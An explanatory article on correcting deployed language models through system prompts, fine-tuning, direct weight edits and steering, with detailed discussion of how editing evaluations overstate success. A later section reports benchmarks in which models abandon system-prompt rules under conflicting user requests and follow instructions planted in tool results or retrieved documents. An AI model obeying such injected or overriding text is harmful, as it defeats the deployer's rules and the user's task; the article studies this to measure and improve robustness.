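# Changing a deployed language model: direct edits compared with system prompts, fine-tuning and steering

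## What can be changed in a model that is already in use

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models at great expense, then deploy them in chat products or other firms' software. Sooner or later, someone finds that a deployed model gives a false answer or has an unwanted habit, and needs to correct it without changing anything else. There are five main ways to try: writing instructions that precede the user's message, training the model further on chosen examples, directly rewriting a small part of its internal numbers, supplying corrected facts from an external store, and adjusting its internal activity while it runs. Much of what each method can and can't do depends on which part of the model it acts on.

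### Tokens, weights, activations and context

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but an unusual surname may take several. The model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", for which GPT models reliably predict "Seattle". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times for a long answer.

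The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output, and contains no sentence about the Space Needle. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 1.5 billion weights. Training sets them by gradient descent, and they stop changing when training ends. The training program runs the model on real text, measures the probability it gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability.

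Activations, the other kind of number, are the intermediate results the model computes from a particular text, so they differ from one text to another. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers: the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the software has retrieved, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's messages. A change to the weights is present in every conversation, while a change to the context lasts only as long as someone keeps including the changed text.

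### Inside one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of similar layers. Each token position carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, and every layer adds two contributions to that state. Leaving out a normalising step, the equations in Meng and colleagues come to this:

new state = old state + *a* + *m*

*m* = W_proj · σ( W_fc · (old state + *a*) )

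The term *a* comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Attention lets the state at the final word "of" reflect the words "Space Needle" several tokens earlier. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the state by a matrix of weights, W_fc, applies a nonlinearity σ (in the simplest version, it replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W_proj. Because the nonlinearity keeps the two matrices from being equivalent to a single matrix, the first can detect particular patterns in the state and the second can produce a different output for each pattern. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into next-token probabilities.

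Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers output facts about a subject, and that attention then carries those facts to the end of the prompt. The best-known direct edits are based on this idea.

Changing one answer in a language model is hard because all text passes through the same weights. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) explain that in most networks a prediction for one input depends on all the parameters, so an update that corrects one answer can spoil others. They measured this effect on a small image classifier with an error rate of 6.3%. Forcing a new label onto a single test image by plain gradient descent shifted the error rate over the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. A better choice of optimiser and layers reduced the shift to 1.77 points. Modern language models have the same difficulty, though these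 figures should not be applied to them. Sinitsin and colleagues also point out that the obvious workaround, a lookup table that overrides the model on the problem input, stops working when someone words the question differently.

### Where each method acts, and who can use it

System prompts and retrieved documents change the context but not the weights. The weights may still favour the old answer, which the added text then has to override each time the model responds. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a published system prompt for one of its chat models, corrects facts and habits this way. It describes a suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, after the end of Claude Opus 5's training data, and adds that Claude knows about this "only from this notice". It also tells the model to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly".

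Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights or context. On every run, the operator adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at some layer to strengthen or weaken a trait.

Fine-tuning and direct edits both change the weights. Fine-tuning resumes gradient descent on a chosen set of examples, and that process determines which weights change and by how much. A direct edit is a weight change computed for one specified fact or behaviour. In locate-then-edit methods, the researcher picks the layers thought to be responsible for a fact, then rewrites a matrix there. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* that these methods aim for "surgical precision", but whether they achieve it has to be tested.

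| Method | What it changes | Who can normally use it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Context | The developer; a business calling a hosted model; anyone running open weights |
| Corrected facts held outside the model | Usually context | Whoever builds the product around the model; a user can paste a fact in by hand |
| Steering vector | Activations | The developer; anyone running open weights |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | The developer; anyone holding open weights; a business, where the provider sells it |
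| Direct edit | Weights | The developer; anyone holding open weights |

An ordinary user can do little except add to the context, though some products have a settings page for standing preferences. A business that calls a hosted model through a programming interface writes its own system prompt and can't count on receiving the provider's corrections. Anthropic's *System prompts*, for example, notes that updates to the prompt in its own apps do not reach customers of its programming interface. Such a business can sometimes pay for fine-tuning as well, although OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve jobs on 6 January 2027. Steering and direct edits require access to the model's internals, which a hosted service does not normally give. This is one reason so many editing experiments use models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download.

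### An outdated fact and a goblin habit

A deployed model may still name a firm's former chief executive because its training text ends before the new one was appointed. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, so the model was about five months out of date at release. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the British prime minister.

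A model can get a fact wrong even if the event happened before its training data ends. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic had to state in Claude 4.6's system prompt that Donald Trump was the current president, inaugurated on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Yet Anthropic says the training data for both the Opus and Sonnet versions runs to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Most likely, the data included text about the inauguration but older text outweighed it, including, by Willison's account, text about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff and no longer needed it.

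Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of how it looked for the cause. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By the time of GPT-5.4, an optional personality called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The investigators traced this to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a score, the reward, determines which outputs become more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them.

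The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of goblins increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Text full of creatures also turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which would help the habit reinforce itself. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company relied on an instruction for Codex, its coding tool. According to TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), the rule appears twice in more than 3,500 words of base instructions and bars talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's query clearly calls for it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the rule for users who want the creatures back, which makes sense only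 if the tendency is still in the weights.

The two cases may well need different methods. The chief executive case has a subject (the firm) and a correct answer, so one can list many of the questions whose answers should change (the edit scope) and check them. Some questions are awkward, because one about who ran the firm three years ago should still get the old name, while one about where its chief executive went to university should get a new answer. Still, the fact has the form that a locate-then-edit method requires. ROME, a method of this kind introduced by Meng and colleagues, treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and uses the last token of the subject's name to work out what to rewrite.

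The goblin habit has no such subject. It can appear in answers to almost any prompt, including ones about databases or gardening, and no single right output exists to replace it. A flat ban would also block too much, since someone writing a fantasy story wants goblins, and OpenAI found that most of the model's uses of "frog" were legitimate. These problems favour instructions, further training or steering, but they don't rule out weight edits for behaviour altogether. Salehoof and colleagues describe a method, DINM, that finds the layer where the activations for a safe and an unsafe response differ most, then trains only the MLP in that layer. A verbal tic spread across every topic is a harder target than harmful answers, which can at least be paired with safe ones.

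### Where direct editing came from, and what the word covers

Salehoof and colleagues credit Sinitsin and colleagues with introducing the field of model editing in 2020. Their "editable training" prepares a network so that a few steps of gradient descent can later fix one mistake with less harm elsewhere. On the image classifier, it cut the shift in test error per edit to 0.86 points. One variant, an early relative of steering, left the weights alone and added a computed vector to the activations. It did almost as well, at 1.06. However, the network needs this training before anyone finds the mistake. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, worked with models that had not been prepared this way, and trained a second network to predict the weight change for a given fact. They constrained changes to the model's other answers rather than to its weights,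 reasoning that even a minimal change in weights can alter many outputs. Later that year, Mitchell and colleagues introduced MEND, a learned editor that worked on models with more than 10 billion parameters. It transforms the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, and the computation stays manageable because each example's gradient for a matrix can be factored into two vectors. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which needs no learned editor. It uses a formula to calculate the change to the second matrix of one MLP in the middle layers.

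Researchers call this work model editing or knowledge editing, and many use those names broadly. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) includes methods that draw on external knowledge and leave the model unchanged. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) counts fine-tuning under constraints as editing. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a way to edit knowledge.

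Loose use of the term "knowledge editing" can mislead readers. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares six methods under that name on whether a changed fact still holds when the question uses another name for the same subject. IKE scores highest, at 88.77, and ROME scores 37.42. But IKE puts demonstrations in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so its score is evidence for prompting rather than for rewriting weights.

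From here on, "direct edit" means a change to the weights that is computed to alter one specified fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone. Correcting a fact in a prompt does not count, nor does further training by gradient descent, which is fine-tuning even when a constraint keeps the change small. MEND starts from a fine-tuning gradient, but it counts as a direct edit because its trained editor turns that gradient into a weight change meant to make a single correction.

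## Stating the change and testing whether it happened

The first step with any method is to write a change request that specifies which answers should change, what they should become, and which must stay the same. Without one, nobody can tell whether a change worked or only passed on the one question somebody tried.

### Writing the request

Norvik Tools is an invented firm. Anna Berg ran it for ten years and now chairs its board, and Daniel Osei has succeeded her as chief executive. The instruction "Make the model say that Osei runs Norvik" specifies only one answer. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the edit scope, the set of inputs whose right answer changes, with an edit that makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister. The scope includes rewordings of "Who is the UK PM?", as well as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or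 false: Theresa May is the UK PM", whose answers are not "Boris Johnson". According to the paper, the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, so a person has to decide where it ends.

For Norvik, the request could look like this:

| Question | Right answer after the change | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Norvik Tools? | Daniel Osei | The edit itself |
| Who runs Norvik these days? | Daniel Osei | Rewording |
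| Is Anna Berg the chief executive of Norvik Tools? | No | Consequence |
| Which firm does Daniel Osei run? | Norvik Tools | Consequence |
| Where did Norvik's chief executive go to university? | Osei's university | Consequence |
| What is Anna Berg's job now? | Chair of Norvik's board | Consequence, but needs a second fact |
| Who ran Norvik three years ago? | Anna Berg | Must not move |
| Who is Norvik's finance director? | Same as before | Must not move |
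| Who is the chief executive of Halden Pumps? | Same as before | Must not move |
| How do I prune a pear tree? | Same as before | Must not move |

The row about Berg's present job is easy to forget. Osei's appointment implies that Berg is no longer chief executive, but not what she does now, so her present job has to be included in the request. Otherwise the model may tell one user that Osei runs Norvik and tell another, who asks about Berg, that Berg runs it.

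An answer that stays the same as before may still be wrong. If the model already names the wrong finance director, that is a separate fault and needs its own request.

The question about Norvik's finance director tests whether a method changes too much because it reacts to the firm's name, and the question about the chief of Halden Pumps tests whether it does so because it reacts to the job title. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested SERAC, a system by Mitchell and colleagues that stores corrections beside the model and uses a classifier to decide when one applies. SERAC preserved 89.3% of answers about neighbouring subjects but only 33.1% of answers to unrelated questions about the edited subject itself. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, had earlier found that SERAC kept 99.5% of answers about a subject's other attributes.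 Because these results differ so much, a good score on somebody else's questions is weak evidence that a method will preserve the answer about Norvik's finance director, and the request should include both kinds of question.

The next step is to put the questions to the unchanged model, because it may already know the answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama 2 7B answered 47.4% correctly before any edit on one of the question sets commonly used to score editing. They then built a new test from questions that each model had first been shown to get wrong. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that had scored nearly 100% on the old sets, corrected only about 60% of these errors in two of the three models. They also found that a model could get a fact wrong in one wording and right in another, so one failed question doesn't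 prove that the model lacks the fact. They dropped questions with several right answers, such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada. Asking for the chief executive of a firm that has joint chief executives would also have more than one right answer.

A request to change the goblin habit has to describe a behaviour rather than particular questions. Mitchell and colleagues tested an edit of this sort. They specified a topic and a sentiment ("singing in the shower", positive), then checked whether the model's opinions on that topic changed while its opinions on other topics didn't. For goblins, the request would state how many answers per thousand mention a creature when nothing in the prompt calls for one, and how low that number should go. It would also list the substitutes to watch for, such as gremlins and trolls, and the prompts whose answers should still mention creatures.

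### Four measures

Researchers score a change with four measures that match the kinds of question in the table. In these measures, *f* is the model before the change and *f′* is the model after it. The expression 1{...} equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

- **Reliability** is how often the changed model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the change: the average of 1{*f′*(*x*) = *y*} over the edit prompts *x*, with new answers *y*.
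- **Generalisation** is how often it gives the new answer to rewordings: the same average, taken over rewordings of the edit prompts.
- **Portability** is how often it draws the right consequences: the same average again, taken over questions that depend on the new fact, where *y* is each question's own right answer.
- **Locality** is how often answers outside the edit scope stay as they were: the average of 1{*f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)} over out-of-scope prompts.

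Yao and colleagues give these formulas in nearly this form. Their results show that a method can score high on one measure and very low on another. They applied FT-L, which fine-tunes a single layer with a limit on how much the weights can change, to GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, FT-L scored 99.90% for reliability and 97.53% for generalisation but 1.02% for locality, meaning that the model learned the new answers but lost almost all its old answers to neighbouring questions.

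ROME scored far better on the ZsRE question set, with 99.18% for reliability, 94.90% for generalisation and 99.19% for locality. Its portability was much lower. It correctly answered 46.42% of reversed questions (the equivalent of "Which firm does Daniel Osei run?") and 50.91% of questions that needed one further step of reasoning (the equivalent of the university question).

Yao and colleagues also tried a harder locality test, in which they put the edited fact in front of an unrelated question. ROME's locality on CounterFact fell from 93.61% to 50.35% with this distraction. This situation is ordinary in a chat product, where a user might ask about Norvik's new chief and then, in the same conversation, ask who runs Halden Pumps.

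When a model is edited repeatedly, the formulas must specify when each measurement is taken and which version of the model is the baseline. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define reliability after *t* edits over all *t* of them, so an early edit that a later one has undone counts as a failure. They measure locality against the original model rather than the model just before the latest edit. Otherwise, many small changes could each pass the test while their total effect went unnoticed.

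### How a test can flatter a method

The formulas don't define what it means for a model to "give" an answer, and that definition matters more than the choice of questions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies four practices in editing research that raise scores.

Teacher forcing is the least obvious way a test can overstate an edit's success. In normal use, a model builds on its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Under teacher forcing, the test software feeds the model the right answer one token at a time and checks only whether the model picks each next token correctly. Suppose "Daniel Osei" is three tokens: "Daniel", "O" and "sei". The edited model picks "Daniel", then "Berg". The software replaces "Berg" with "O", and the model correctly continues with "sei". The model gets two of the three tokens right, but a real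 user would have read "Daniel Berg", which isn't the name of anyone at the firm.

That example also shows partial-match scoring, which gives credit for each right token even when the whole answer is wrong. A third habit is to cut the output off at the length of the right answer, although edited models often keep going. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked about April Fools' Day, correctly answered April 1st but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the output off hides both faults, and it depends on the length of the right answer, which isn't available to any deployed system. Finally, many tests use exactly the same prompt as the edit, without the short instruction that normally precedes a question.

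Yang and colleagues removed these habits in controlled experiments on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. Put in order, their results show how a near-perfect score comes apart:

| Test conditions (each row adds one change) | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four habits in place | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| A short instruction precedes the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
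| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A judge model marks the answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model stops where it naturally would | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

MEMIT, ROME's successor, writes many facts at once across several layers. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections in an added component. For ROME, more than half of the total fall comes from the last row, where the model has to end its own answer. GRACE mostly fails much earlier, once an instruction changes the wording of the prompt.

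### The fall from 96% to 38.5%

For their main experiment, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions drawn from three established question-answering sets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, which holds real Google searches. They tested six methods on three models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), using only questions the model had got wrong before the edit. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. One of the methods, MEND, did not work with Llama 3's architecture, so the results omit that combination.

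Under the usual scoring, average reliability was about 96%. Under realistic scoring it was 38.5% on Llama 2 and 38.9% across all three models. Harder questions explain little of this, because the same switch in scoring cut the average on ZsRE from 95.6% to 43.8% and on CounterFact from 96.5% to 55.7%. The results for Llama 2 on QAEdit were:

| Method | What it changes | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring | Realistic scoring after 1,000 edits |
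|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Weights, by fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | Weights, by direct edit | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | Weights, by direct edit | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | Weights, by direct edit | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | An added memory | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | An added store of corrections | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Half the methods in the headline average of 38.5% are not direct edits in the sense used here, and GRACE's low score pulls the average down a long way. ROME and MEMIT corrected between 55% and 69% of errors, depending on the model, which is well above the average but poor for methods with a reputation for precision. Plain fine-tuning did about as well as either. ROME's 69.1% came from Llama 3, but the controlled experiment left it at 55.6% on the same model, so the steps in that experiment deserve more weight than its end points.

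The last column comes from applying 1,000 edits one after another to the same model. Reliability averaged 9.3% across the three models. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the remaining results averaged about 3%. No direct editing method exceeded 0.2% on any of the three models.

The realistic scoring is open to objections too. The judge model has instructions to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, so a model that printed "Röntgen" five times failed even though the edit had plainly given it the new answer. That rule is fair for testing whether a customer would accept the output, but it understates how often the edit put the right name into the model. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that a judge's verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its instructions, and that letting a model run to 512 tokens when the right answer has fewer than five introduces another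 bias.

Their own figures still support the main complaint. They tested three newer editors on Llama 3 8B, including AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method that confines each change to directions that should leave preserved knowledge undisturbed. AlphaEdit scored 96.16% for reliability with teacher forcing, 78.00% by exact match without it, and 84.40% with a judge. UltraEdit scored 89.88%, 58.50% and 56.60% on the same three measures. The unedited model scored 45.74% with teacher forcing but gave the exact answer to only 18.10% of the same questions, so a teacher-forced score near 46% can mean that the edit changed nothing.

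The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that MEMIT beat the other editors on CounterFact when the test compared candidate answers, but came last under the other two scoring methods.

Methods and some of the testing have improved since the Mirage study. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) used the Mirage study's realistic protocol after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. On ZsRE, with a question-answering instruction before each question, AlphaEdit reached 70.1% reliability and CrispEdit's own method, a constrained form of fine-tuning, reached 80.5%. Without the instruction, they fell to 48.1% and 57.4%, so even the better methods produce edits that depend on how someone asks. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) extended another corrected version of fine-tuning to 100,000 edits and to models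 with 72 billion weights. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) measures locality both with teacher forcing and with the model writing freely.

### Measuring what did not change

The formula for locality compares the changed model with the original model. Many researchers instead compare the changed model with a reference answer from the dataset, which is a different test. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) describes the problems this causes.

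The model may not have given the reference answer even before the edit. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B, and its answers agreed with the reference for only about 33% of them. For the other two thirds, the test can't show whether an edit destroyed the model's knowledge, because the model didn't have it.

A reference answer also allows only one wording, so "MIT" fails where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even when the model's answer agreed with the reference in substance, it matched the exact string only 0.5% of the time. Teacher forcing instead inflates scores, because once the software has supplied "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Llama 3 scored 37.6% this way on the questions it had got wrong.

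CounterFact's usual locality test has a different weakness, because it checks only that the model still assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the edit's new one. If an edit to Norvik made the model name a third person as head of Halden Pumps, the model could still pass.

Liu and colleagues propose going back to the before-and-after comparison. They take the probabilities that the model gives for the token right after the question, list the *k* most likely tokens before the edit (*A*) and after it (*B*), and compute the overlap:

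overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / *k*

With *k* = 1, this is how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. To see which measure detects damage, they made 2,000 edits with MEMIT while varying the setting that protects other knowledge, from very strong to very weak. On ZsRE, the usual teacher-forced score barely changed, staying between 39.4% and 43.4%, slightly above the unedited model's 38.5%. Over the same range, the share of questions with an unchanged most likely token fell from 82.6% to 29.4%.

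They also ranked ten editing methods by locality on each of two datasets. The two rankings were almost unrelated with the usual scores (an average rank correlation of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings) but similar with the before-and-after measures (0.82).

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the new measure also has a limitation, since it covers only the position right after the question. A model that now begins its answer with "It is" instead of "The" counts as changed, though the answer may be the same, and the measure misses any error that comes after an unchanged opening. It works well for flagging possible changes, but someone has to compare the full answers to find out whether and how they differ.

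### What a clean sample rules out

If a tester asks 100 unrelated questions before and after the change and none of the answers differ, the change may still have affected answers to questions that weren't in the test.

Let *p* be the true share of unrelated answers that the change alters. If the 100 questions are a random sample, the chance that none of them shows a difference is (1 − *p*)^100. For *p* = 1%, that chance is about 37%, so finding no differences would not be surprising. The chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the tester can rule out rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. The change could still alter up to about 30,000 of every million unrelated answers a product gives.

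If *n* questions produce no differences, the upper limit on the rate of differences is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes around 3,000 questions. If two of the 100 answers had changed, the observed rate would be 2%, but the upper limit would be about 6%.

The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users really ask. It doesn't hold for a hundred questions that a tester made up, even if they reveal no problems. But a random sample of ordinary traffic may contain no questions about Norvik, so the request lists the nearby questions by hand.

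Testing for a rare habit requires a large sample for the same reason. If a model mentions goblins in one answer out of 200, a batch of 100 answers will contain no goblins about 61% of the time, even if the model is unchanged. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only after about 600 answers in a row without a goblin.

### A test plan for any method

All of this applies to other methods as well as weight edits. A prompt can also disturb unrelated answers. When Yao and colleagues tested the prompting method IKE on CounterFact, its locality was 35.57%. For a system prompt, the "unchanged model" below means the model with the old prompt, and for fine-tuning it means the model before the extra training.

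1. Write the change request, with separate lists for the edit, its rewordings, its consequences and the nearby answers that must not move. Someone other than the person making the change should write the rewordings.
2. Put every question to the unchanged model in the real product setup and save the full answers. Remove edit questions that it already gets right. Ask the unrelated ones twice, because a model that picks tokens partly at random will vary its answers without any change.
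3. Make the change and ask everything again under the same conditions, with the real system prompt and the model's normal way of generating and stopping. Ask some of the nearby questions in a conversation that has already mentioned the new fact.
4. Judge whole answers. A judge model can handle the volume if a person checks a sample of its verdicts. Report the four measures separately, since an average would have made FT-L look respectable.
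5. Compare the unrelated answers with the saved ones, on a random sample of real traffic. Choose its size from the highest rate of damage that would be tolerable.
6. Keep the tests and run them again after every later change. If the weights have changed, add a test of general ability, and if people will rely on the new fact in reasoning, add questions that deny it or ask the model to check it.

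## Changing behaviour with a system prompt

The quickest way to change a deployed model's behaviour is to add a sentence to its system prompt. A business can write "Don't mention goblins unless the user does" and have it in every conversation the same day. The weights don't change, so the rule works only if that sentence influences every answer strongly enough, whatever else the context contains.

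### Why a model follows its system prompt

Software joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new question into one sequence of tokens, usually with markers that show where each part begins. The model's arithmetic doesn't force the answer to agree with one part over another. Training that favours the system prompt when instructions conflict teaches the model to give it more authority, but imperfectly. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody programs this authority in, although people often compare it to an administrator's privileges on a computer.

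Mu and colleagues' own experiment shows how much that training matters. They collected 1,850 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar site, HuggingChat, and had another model write about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on a mixture that included good answers to these messages and pairs of good and bad ones. The fine-tuned model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on all their tests, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini specifically to give system prompts priority. DeepSeek R1, a far larger model, did worse than the small Llama on every test. Its published template puts the system prompt at the front of the conversation with no marker of its own, which Mu and colleagues read as a sign that DeepSeek didn't prioritise following system prompts.

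Someone who runs the model can also turn up the prompt's influence directly. Mu and colleagues tried a method called classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. In its basic form, each possible next token gets the score

*s* = *s*₀ + γ(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

where *s*₀ is its score without the prompt, *s*₁ is its score with the prompt, and γ sets the strength. At γ = 1 the model behaves normally, and above 1 the prompt counts for more. This helped the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on most tests but did little for the version with the extra training, perhaps because that version already gave the prompt enough influence.

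A deployed model often has several layers of instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack in which the provider's rules come first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. The people who write one layer often can't read the others, so a business's rule may fail because of an instruction in another layer that the business has never seen.

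### Writing and testing a rule

A rule should be specific enough that someone can check whether an answer broke it. Mu and colleagues count only such rules as guardrails, so they include "answer in English" but not "be humorous". For the goblin habit, testers could disagree about whether an answer broke the rule "avoid whimsical language", whereas a text search can catch most violations of a rule that names the creatures. However, a model told not to mention goblins can switch to gremlins.

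The rule itself should include its exceptions. A rule against mentioning goblins, for example, needs exceptions for fantasy stories and for code that contains a file called goblin.py. The rule also has to specify whether a user can override it. A company would probably want a ban on legal advice to hold even if a user objects, but would probably let a user override a ban on goblins.

Then the developer tests the rule in an otherwise empty system prompt, using the questions from the change request. If the rule fails, either it is poorly worded or the model can't do what it requires. If it passes, the developer adds it to the full prompt and reruns the tests for the new rule and all the old ones. The old rules need retesting because, as *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) notes, a dropped instruction raises no error. When a rule works alone but not in the full prompt, removing the other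 lines one at a time usually shows which one is interfering.

The last test checks whether the model follows the rule at the first, tenth and fiftieth turns of a long conversation. Neumann and colleagues also recommend setting the pass mark before release, rather than after seeing the results, and recording each version of the prompt with the reason for each change.

### When the user asks for the opposite

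McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured in *IH-BENCHMARK* how often models keep a system-prompt rule when a user's message conflicts with it. They built 499 such conflicts and ran each one five times on 32 model configurations. In one conflict, the rule bans the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". A program checks the answer where it can, and a judge model checks things like whether the answer strayed onto a forbidden topic.

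On average, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, 95.6% for Gemma 4 31B, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. When the user's request was compatible with the rule, the average rose to 96.6%, so most of the failures came from the conflict between the request and the rule, not from an inability to follow the rule. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 already have successors, which may do better.

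Compliance varied widely by kind of rule, so a model's overall score doesn't reliably predict whether it will obey a particular one. Models kept to permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. When the system prompt required certain details from a record and the user wanted them left out, the models included them in 68.7% of cases.

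The wording of a rule made a large difference to how often models followed it. On 99 conflicts that McCauley and colleagues wrote in three versions, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses that closed off workarounds and an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. Adding a scripted refusal as well lowered it to 85.0%, but that drop is hard to interpret because the model then passed only if it both followed the rule and gave the prescribed refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. It seems sensible to state that a rule holds even when the user objects, and to script the refusal only if its exact words matter.

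Models followed a rule slightly less often when an ordinary-looking request happened to require breaking it (83.1%) than when a user directly asked them to break it (85.8%). The gap was much wider for Grok 4.20, at 86.3% against 96.3%. Tests that include only direct requests will miss the violations caused by ordinary-looking ones.

Retrieved documents and tool results can also contain instructions. McCauley and colleagues tested whether models would stick to the user's task when such text told them to do something else, and the average score was 69.6%. A model that does well on conflicts with users can do much worse on conflicts with tool results. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% on the former and 61.2% on the latter. All these tests used a single user message, so they don't measure how models behave in long conversations.

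### How many rules a prompt can hold

Suppose a prompt contains ten rules and the model follows each in 95% of its answers. If the failures are independent, it follows all ten in about 60% of answers (0.95¹⁰). Under the same assumption, it would have to follow each rule in about 99.5% of answers to follow all ten in 95%. If the failures are not independent, the share of answers that follow all ten could be anywhere from 50%, if no two rules fail in the same answer, to 95%, if all ten always fail together.

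In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models 1 to 12 constraints at a time to test whether failures on different constraints are independent. The correlation between failures averaged 0.067, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always together, so multiplying a single model's success rates on each constraint gives a fair approximation of how often it keeps them all. This doesn't work with rates averaged across models. With eight constraints, the models kept each one about 41% of the time on average. Multiplying those rates gives less than 0.1%, but the models kept all eight in 5.7% of cases, most likely because a few strong models accounted for most of the complete successes.

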